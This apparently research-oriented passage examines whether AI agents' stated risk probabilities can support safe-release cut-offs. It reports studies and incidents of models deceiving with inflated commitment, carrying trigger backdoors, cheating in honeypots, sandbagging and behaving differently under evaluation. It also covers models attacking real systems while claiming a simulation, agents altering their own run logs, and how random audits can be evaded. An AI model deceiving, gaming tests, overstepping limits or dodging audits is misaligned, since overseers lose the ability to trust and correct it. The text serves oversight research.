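All four views need informative reports, and even modest differences in how well the reports rank safe actions above unsafe ones can greatly change how many actions an operator can release. Suppose 2% of an agent's proposed actions are unsafe, the operator wants at most 1% of released actions to be unsafe, and she has plenty of labels. If the log odds of the reports follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe and one for unsafe actions, she can release about 2.5% of all actions at an AUROC of 0.58, about 55% at 0.70, and about 90% at 0.85.

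Researchers have published hardly any experiments in which they asked an agent how likely its next action was to be unsafe and then checked whether it was. Those who want calibrated probabilities of harm usually get them from a separate model. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of a reply from the probabilities that a language model assigned to possible words near the start of the reply. *NEXUS* (2026) scores an agent's plan from nine features, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible. The evidence on what agents know is therefore indirect and comes from models that predicted their own refusals, their own misconduct, the success of their work or the truth of their answers.

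### Predicting their own refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics. The requests ranged from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context that didn't include the prediction.

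| Model | Predictions right | Calibration error | Right on mixed requests | Right at top confidence | Right at lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 78–79% | 98.3% | about 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 75% | 96.4% | about 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 66–69% | 89.8% | about 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 56–67% | 76.3% | about 94% |

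(The last column follows from the overall accuracy and the share of predictions made at top confidence.)

Each request came in three wordings. Accuracy fell sharply on the mixed requests, where the model refused some wordings and answered others. Someone who always guessed the model's more common response to such a request would be right two times in three, and GPT-5.2 and Llama did about as well or worse.

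GPT-5.2 gave 87% of its predictions top confidence and made 80% of its errors at that level, so a lower rating was only a weak sign of an error. Llama was right more often when it was less confident. Only the Claude models' ratings would have helped an operator much in deciding which predictions to check.

A model that can predict its refusals may still be unable to predict harm. A refusal is the model's own response, and in this test it depended only on the text of the request, while the harm done by a deletion depends on what is in the directory. An agent could correctly predict that it will run the command without knowing that the files are the only copy. The test also rewards consistency rather than safety, so a model that correctly predicted it would answer every harmful request would get a perfect score.

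### Predicting their own misconduct

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied behaviour that is closer to harm. They used nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking company policy to measure how often each of twelve models misbehaved in different situations. Three of the twelve were versions of another model on the list with reasoning switched on. They then asked the models to predict those rates. The figures below are average correlations between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect linear one.

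| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' average answer about themselves, shown the exact test items | 0.35 |
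| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. Its answers about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not describe themselves significantly more accurately than smaller ones. However, on the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general.

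An operator who uses a cut-off needs reports that rank actions by risk. Her agent could provide these from general knowledge of which commands tend to go wrong, even without self-knowledge. She might even do better to ask how risky the action would be if any capable agent took it. General knowledge is not enough when her agent has an unusual weakness, because the agent is unlikely to know about it.

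There is some evidence that self-reports can distinguish a broadly harmful model from an ordinary one. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training on bad examples of code or trivia. When asked to rate their own harmfulness, these models gave average scores of 0.36 (code) and 0.62 (trivia), compared with 0.04 before this training. These results compare different models, but a cut-off requires one model to rank its own actions, and Blandfort and Pawar found little self-knowledge of that kind.

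### Recognising a danger and acting anyway

Sometimes an agent has all the facts it needs and still does harm. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks in which no single page shows the danger. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 took the harmful step in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When the user's instruction spelled out the conflict in one sentence, they did so in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs.

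The agents had nearly always opened the page with the decisive information, and many had understood it. In over 80% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model stated the conflict in its written reasoning before confirming the booking or order. Claude and GPT models caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations tested left more than a third of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished.

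*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined why three open-weight models sometimes prefer actions that they judge should be blocked. The researchers described an action that was possible but against the rules, then asked the model either to judge it (ALLOW or BLOCK) or to choose its next step. In some cases the model judged BLOCK and still preferred the action. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to push its judgment strongly towards BLOCK. This had little effect on its preference among actions, only 1.0% to 3.6% of the effect of an alteration designed to change the action directly.

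Other papers also find a gap between what models recognise and what they do. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports that phone agents recognised many of 144 misuse tasks as harmful when asked to judge them, yet carried them out when asked to act. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but ignored it when deciding, even when errors carried severe penalties. *AURA-Eval* (2026) found that agents acted more safely when their reasoning explicitly weighed a risk, but even then about half of the actions of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, were unsafe.

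These findings are discouraging for anyone who relies on an agent to restrain itself. They are less discouraging for an operator who sets a cut-off on the agent's stated probability, because the operator can enforce it even if the agent would ignore its own judgment. If an agent would judge an action as BLOCK and then take it anyway, the operator can prevent the harm by asking for the judgment first and enforcing it. The operator should ask for it as a separate question and show the agent all the relevant pages.

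Enforcing the report can't help when the agent doesn't notice the risk. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gave agents unsafe third-party skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. GPT-5.4 went ahead without noticing the risk in 16.7% of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 48.7%. Some harms also appear only several steps later. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested systems that forecast the consequences of an action before the agent takes it, and found the forecasts unreliable, especially over longer horizons. Some of the safety gains persisted even when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so a warning step can make an agent safer even if its predictions are inaccurate.

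Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told twelve models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. The average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score more than doubled. But all 144 scenarios were designed to be risky, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would also quit harmless tasks.

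### Overconfidence about their own work

The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far too optimistic. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Across all models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

Models' estimates didn't clearly improve when they saw more of the work. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before the work began, when the model could read the code but not run it. These ranked tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished solution, with AUROCs of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 100 tasks, the differences aren't statistically significant, but the researchers suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution raises the model's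 confidence. Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. For 87% of the tasks, all three made the same prediction before the work began about whether an attempt would succeed, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. An operator who asks a second model to confirm the first one's report may therefore get the same wrong answer.

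Research agents show similar optimism. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents predicted a range for their next program's score. The actual score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the set-up, and most of the scores that missed were below it. The agents' predictions did not improve during a run, although they could see how earlier ones had turned out.

A failed program or a low score usually harms nobody. But an agent that can't tell whether its change to a program works may also be unable to tell whether the change breaks something else.

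### Confidence that peaks on fabrications

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters were most confident when they invented plausible answers. The test included questions with known answers and questions designed to trigger invention, for example about a syndrome that doesn't exist. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

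Shen's small models mostly scored near 0.5 on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so the inversion probably depends on the kind of question. An agent could be misled in a similar way if it invents a reason why a command is safe, such as a backup that doesn't exist.

Mason and Anand also prove that a supervisor who sees only text can't reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions. In the first step of the proof, they consider a question about a study that may or may not exist. A model that sees only the question must respond the same way in both cases, so it can't answer when the study exists and abstain when it doesn't. This doesn't rule out useful probabilities, because a model that can't tell which case it is in could honestly state 50%.

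### Reading the internal signal

A model's internal activity may reveal more about whether its answers are correct than its stated confidence does. As a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict another quantity. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the model hadn't been asked about its confidence.

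Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the two probes, the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer, so their directions were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

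The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because activations have thousands of dimensions, where even two random directions are almost perpendicular. Perpendicular signals can also be correlated across questions. The stronger evidence is that the first probe predicted accuracy well while the stated confidence was poorly calibrated.

How the model was asked for its confidence also mattered. The directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26, when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but the cosine fell as low as −0.63 when it did both in the same reply. This fits Kaddour and colleagues' tentative finding that estimates made before the work were slightly better, and it is another reason to ask for the confidence rating separately from the solution.

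Miao and Ungar then built a system that reads the internal estimate and adjusts the activations until the stated confidence matches it. This improved calibration four- to sevenfold. An operator could skip the adjustment and apply her cut-off directly to the probe's output, because a certificate is valid whichever score she uses. She would need labelled cases to fit the probe and access to the model's activations.

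Results on accuracy may not carry over to safety, but Chen and colleagues found something similar in their study of blocked actions. A probe fitted while a model was judging safety could also tell allowed from forbidden actions while the model was choosing what to do. Its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88 in each model's best layer, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. Those scores are much better than most of the scores for stated confidence above, although the scenarios were simple and the rules were written into them.

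Internal signals can fail too. Mason and Anand found that token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words, detected fabrications with an AUROC of 0.757. For citations, however, entropy was lower for invented references than for real ones, because the models produced the invented ones more fluently. They argue that ordinary training can't easily separate entropy from correctness. Hathidara provides a counterexample. When an agent was trained to state its chance of success in two text-based environments, a game world and an online shop, the AUROC of an entropy signal fell to 0.399 and 0.430. The agent had become most decisive at steps in runs that failed. A probe or entropy score therefore needs recalibrating after every model update.

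### Belief and commitment

A model may also know that what it tells the user is false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of their answers was to be correct (belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). In honest answers, the two were close or belief was higher, but in deceptive answers, commitment was usually higher.

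Commitment was also easy to raise. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give a false answer and report the highest confidence it could justify, its average commitment to deceptive answers was 0.85, up from 0.44 when they told it only to appear honest. Its belief in those answers stayed below 0.08 in both cases. In 78% of blind comparisons, people said they would be more likely to follow the deceptive answer with the higher commitment.

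Low stated belief was a useful warning sign of deception, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the tests included instructions to give false answers. That figure pools answers given under different instructions, so part of it may reflect the instructions rather than the deception. When models deceived without being asked for a false answer, the best AUROC was 0.89, and another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 0.72 on one set of scenarios.

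Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely after a trigger, such as a female name in the user's message. Versions of Gemma and Qwen with this trigger assigned their false answers an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87, respectively. For the Qwen version, no confidence measure did much better or worse than chance. The training seems to have changed which answers these models rate as true, not just which answers they give the user. An agent with such a hidden fault could report a low risk for exactly the actions that the fault makes dangerous.

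An operator should therefore ask an agent how likely a deletion is to do harm. If she asks how confident it is in the deletion, it may report how well it can defend the decision. Even with the better question, the detection rates above may be too favourable, because the models in these tests lost nothing by admitting doubt. In the Confidence Game, where a model could lose its fee by giving a low report, its reports became less informative.

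### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration works when reports are wrong by a consistent amount. An agent that always understates its risks can still rank them correctly, and a few hundred labelled cases may be enough to correct most of the error. Part of the understatement that Blandfort and Pawar found when models described themselves is consistent in this way, as is most of the coding agents' optimism. Inverted reports can also be corrected if the inversion is stable. Reversing their order turns an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, but an operator who did this for invented facts would have to check that the same reversal held for commands.

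Shen's proof showed that order-preserving corrections cannot fix poor ranking. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured stated confidence in twelve settings and found AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.94. In the setting with the lowest AUROC, a correction fitted to labelled cases cut the calibration error from 0.397 to 0.010, but the AUROC fell from 0.583 to 0.549. The corrected probabilities were accurate on average but almost useless for choosing which cases to trust.

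To improve the ranking, an operator has to get new information into the report, for example by asking a different question. Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs in a finished solution before estimating its chance of success. In one case, a reviewer had given a one-line change an 85% chance. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would drop the new field and gave the change 25%, and it did fail. Over all tasks, however, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, which simple rescaling could have achieved with less computation. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, which raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, but the sample is too small to be sure that this gain is real.

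Training can make a model's stated confidence more informative. Hathidara rewarded a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating at each step a probability that matched the task's eventual outcome. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain was trivial, since long runs fail more often and the agent can see how many steps it has taken. In two of the three environments, a formula using only the step number and output length did at least as well as the trained agent. With these two factors removed, the trained confidence still had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was close to chance.

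When Hathidara trained the agent on live tasks, it learned mainly to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart. An operator deciding whether to allow a single deletion needs her agent to tell these attempts apart, because most of its dangerous commands will occur in tasks that usually go well.

Neither training nor recalibration can give an agent a fact it has no way of inferring, such as whether a directory's files exist anywhere else. To find out, the agent would have to look for a backup before it states a probability.

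## Whether models act the same in tests and in use

Calibrating a cut-off on test cases assumes that the agent will report and act in much the same way in real use. Operators can't take this for granted, because leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. But a model that suspects a test may still act as it otherwise would, and in one comparison of six models, all six did worse in safety tests than in real use.

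### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

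The rates for older models were much lower, although the tests were different. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave a rate of 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

In assessing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted how often the idea of a test was linked to a concrete choice the model made, which is narrower than counting how often the model suspected a test. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the readings showed such a link. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from the system card Anthropic published with the model, as quoted by cheema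 (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema criticizes the system card for hardly estimating how the model's choices changed. A model that spots a test could become either more or less careful.

Neither figure measures how often a model suspects a test during real work, and the operator needs that rate as well as the rate in tests. Suppose her agent suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 90% of real ones. Someone who knew only whether the agent suspected a test would correctly identify a case as test or real 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If it suspected a test in only 10% of real cases, they would be right 93% of the time. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this gap in the evidence is hard to avoid, because validating any measure of test awareness, even a probe of the model's internal activity, requires data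 from deployment.

### Whether the suspicion changes what they do

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they injected it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

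A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that how a model responds to being told it is in a test can change quickly between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a honeypot, a task built to tempt them into cheating. Some prompts began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An operator who had calibrated on Fable 5.2 with the line would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

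The post calls its results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment and one added line. It also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the honeypots made Fable 5.2, the newer model, look safer than it is.

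Other studies suggest that suspicion doesn't always make models behave better. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where four employees have personal agents divide up upcoming work. Two of them, Alice and Carol, have each told colleagues in confidence that they won't work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them must. Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for concrete reasons. Neither Alice's agent nor Carol's can be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the task without Bob all at once, and nobody tells the agents to lie.

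At the standard confidentiality setting, 135 of 140 agents built on open-weight models tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of those, 107 gave a false reason or presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason. Taraz and colleagues also often saw agents say they suspected they were in a test. The high rate of deception suggests that this suspicion doesn't reliably make agents honest, but the counts don't separate suspicious agents from the rest, so we can't tell from them how much difference suspicion made.

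*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) directly compares how models behave in tests and in real use, which few researchers outside an AI company could do. It looks at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use.

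The researchers then changed what the agents were told about the test. Telling them that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what it was meant to measure changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The gap between tests and production was also largest for the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of the objective. For example, an agent that believes a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

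A cut-off calibrated on tests like these would probably be too strict, so the operator would release fewer actions but lose no safety. She can't assume the cut-off will err that way, though, because an agent that correctly guesses a test is about safety may do better there than in use, which would make the cut-off too lax.

### Taking the real world for a test

A model can also be wrong about whether its environment is real or simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

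In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to mention possible real-world harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

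When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same computer outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards an answer that let it continue. An internal research model made a similar mistake when it decided it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised that the internet was real and stopped, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

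AISI had a similar incident in its own testing, where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the situation as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

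These findings matter for stated probabilities as well as for actions. An agent that believes nobody real is at risk could honestly report p = 0.01 for an attack that does real damage. Answers to direct questions in AISI's experiments suggest that asking the agent separately can produce a better estimate. But the answer may depend on who the agent thinks will read it. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its reply. An operator should therefore ask for p in exactly the same way in calibration and in use, and tell the agent the same things about who will read its answer.

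An agent that convinces itself that nothing is real will probably do so in tests too, so calibration can reveal the danger if the testers label its attacks as unsafe. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's replica of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect the evaluation. More tests of the same kind can't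 settle this because both explanations predict the same results, as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

### Making tests harder to recognise

One response is to remove the cues. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes an OpenAI method in which the new model continues real conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details, so the test cases look like real use. OpenAI also tried the method with about 100,000 conversations from a public collection, which outsiders could use too, but warns that older conversations may miss failures that occur in current use.

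A developer can instead train the model to ignore the cues. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, penalised models during fine-tuning when a probe could detect from their internal activity whether they were in a test. This reduced behaviour that depended on the setting, without a measurable loss of usefulness. In some cases, though, the probe could still detect the setting after the behaviour had gone, and in others a stronger penalty temporarily brought the behaviour back. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the training makes such behaviour harder for a model but can't guarantee its removal.

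Researchers also look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and a December 2025 study by AISI compared ten ways to detect it. A simple statistical sign is a score far below chance on multiple-choice questions, because a model can avoid the right answers that consistently only if it can identify them. A model that deliberately gets a mediocre score would pass this check.

### Auditing live actions at random

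The operator can avoid the problem by calibrating on real work instead of tests. The system logs every released action with the agent's report. At the end of the month, the operator draws a random sample from the log and has an auditor label it.

Suppose the log holds N = 100,000 actions, of which K were unsafe. Nobody knows K, but by the time of the draw it can no longer change. A random number generator picks n = 3,000 actions, so that every possible set of 3,000 has the same chance. The chance that the sample contains no unsafe action is

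C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)ᴷ = 0.97ᴷ.

| Unsafe actions among the 100,000 | Chance that the sample misses them all |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 99 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 0.2% |

If 99 or more actions were unsafe, the audit would have less than a 5% chance of finding none of them. So if the auditor finds none, the operator can state, with δ = 0.05, that at most 98 of the 100,000 actions were unsafe. Any unsafe actions must be among the 97,000 that were not audited, so the upper bound on the unsafe share of those is about 0.1%.

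The calculation doesn't depend on the agent's strategy. The agent may have saved its unsafe actions for weekends, inexperienced customers or moments when it felt sure that nobody was testing it. But the sample is drawn at random afterwards, so each unsafe action still has a 3% chance of being audited. Random selection also makes the audited and unaudited actions exchangeable, so the operator doesn't have to assume that they are. The guarantee holds even if the agent correctly suspects that any of its actions may be audited, because it can't tell which 3% to be careful with.

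The auditor has to choose sessions at random. If the auditor looks only at sessions that a safety system has flagged, as Anthropic did when it measured harm in Claude Code, the result doesn't bound the harm in the other sessions.

The audit can still give a useful bound if it finds unsafe actions. One unsafe action in 3,000 gives a bound of about 0.16%, three give 0.26% and ten give 0.56%.

The same sample can also show whether a stricter cut-off would have been safer. Suppose the operator released everything with p ≤ 0.05, and the auditor finds 6 unsafe actions among the 3,000 audited. Of these 3,000 actions, 2,400 had p ≤ 0.02, and only one of those was unsafe. If the auditor chose both cut-offs before the audit and splits δ equally between them, the Clopper–Pearson bounds are about 0.43% for the cut-off of 0.05 and 0.23% for 0.02. Only the stricter cut-off has a bound within a budget of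 0.3%, so the operator should have used that one.

She can also audit the most dangerous kinds of action more heavily. If 2,000 of the 100,000 actions are deletions, a uniform 3% audit will check about 60 of them, and a clean result would still allow up to about 95 unsafe deletions, or nearly 5%. If she sets aside 600 of her 3,000 audits for deletions, a clean result means at most 8 unsafe deletions, or 0.4%. The bound for the other actions loosens only slightly.

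### What the audit leaves open

The bound counts only harm that the auditor can recognise. If the auditor notices each unsafe action with probability one half, the bound after a clean sample rises from 98 unsafe actions to about 200. An agent could lower that probability further by choosing harms that are hard to see or by explaining them away. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model's surroundings were simulated.

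The agent must also be unable to predict which actions the operator will audit. If she always checks the first hundred of the day, the agent can behave well for those and differently afterwards. The log must be complete, and the agent must be unable to alter it. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts, and a random sample from an incomplete log would likewise miss any incident that the log left out. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that agents based on its GPT-6 Astra model had tried to alter the records of their own runs.

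An audit comes after the harm has happened. If the agent suddenly turns dangerous and takes 1,000 unsafe actions in a month, an audit at the end of the month will almost certainly detect the change, but only after all 1,000. The operator can shorten the delay by deciding at random, just after each action, whether to audit it. If each action has a 3% chance of being audited, the agent will on average take about 33 unsafe actions before one is audited, counting the audited one. That may be tolerable if the agent is deleting log files that can be restored from a backup, but not if a single action can do irreparable damage.

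A clean audit for December also gives no guarantee for January. The operator can repeat the audit every month, but for all twelve bounds in a year to hold together with 95% probability, she has to use δ = 0.05/12 for each. The bound from a clean sample then rises from 98 unsafe actions a month to about 180. Each bound still covers only a past month, so to rely on the record for the month ahead, she has to assume that the agent will behave as before, which is hardest to justify just after a model update.

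## Whether rare harms can be counted

A random audit makes the labelled actions representative of the rest, but someone still has to label enough of them, and label them correctly. Small risks matter because agents act often. If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, an agent that takes 200 actions per task does harm in about 2% of its tasks. An operator needs about 30,000 labelled actions, none of them harmful, to certify that the rate of unsafe actions is no higher than one in 10,000, even if the agent is honest and consistent.

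### How many clean cases a small risk takes

The best record an agent can have is no unsafe action among n labelled ones. If each action carries an independent risk r, the chance of such a record is (1 − r)ⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the risk at which this chance equals δ:

r = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At δ = 0.05 this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Risk to certify | Clean cases at δ = 0.05 | Clean cases at δ = 0.01 | Labelling time at δ = 0.05, one minute per case |
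|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 12 working weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 2.5 working years |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 25 working years |

A smaller δ requires relatively few more labels, but each tenfold cut in the risk requires ten times as many labels. Actions the operator would have held back don't count towards n.

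An agent will rarely complete the required cases without an unsafe action unless its true risk is far below the limit being certified. The chance is only 22% if its risk is half that limit, and 74% if its risk is a tenth of it. After one unsafe action, the Clopper–Pearson bound requires 473 cases instead of 299 to certify a risk of at most 1%.

### What software engineers learned

Engineers faced the same arithmetic problem when computers began controlling aircraft and nuclear plants. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement isn't excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

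They then ask what a clean record tells someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its chance of running for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t),

which is one half when t = t₀. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion, or about 114,000 years. Prior belief can replace testing, but then it does nearly all the work. Someone who can test for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must essentially believe in the million beforehand.

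In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait for a single failure if the chance of failure was one in a billion per ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They found an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than they run in normal use. If a system receives one input a day and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. But they warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. An agent's operator has the same problem, because she can run thousands of copies at once but still has to find out which of their actions were unsafe.

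Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would rule that out. The same is true when an agent's operator updates its model.

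Two decades after submitting their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether testers could trust the simulation and the program that checked the results. They also wrote that the limit on what reliability can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence someone can collect about it, correcting readers who had cited them for a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 uses. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

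Researchers have also found a more careful way to use prior belief. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, develop further, an assessor states only the beliefs she can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an operator is 90% sure before testing that her agent's risk is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the risk is exactly 1 in 100,000 if she is right and just over 1 in 10,000 if she is wrong. After k clean cases, the odds that she is right are

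9 × ((1 − 0.00001) / (1 − 0.0001))ᵏ.

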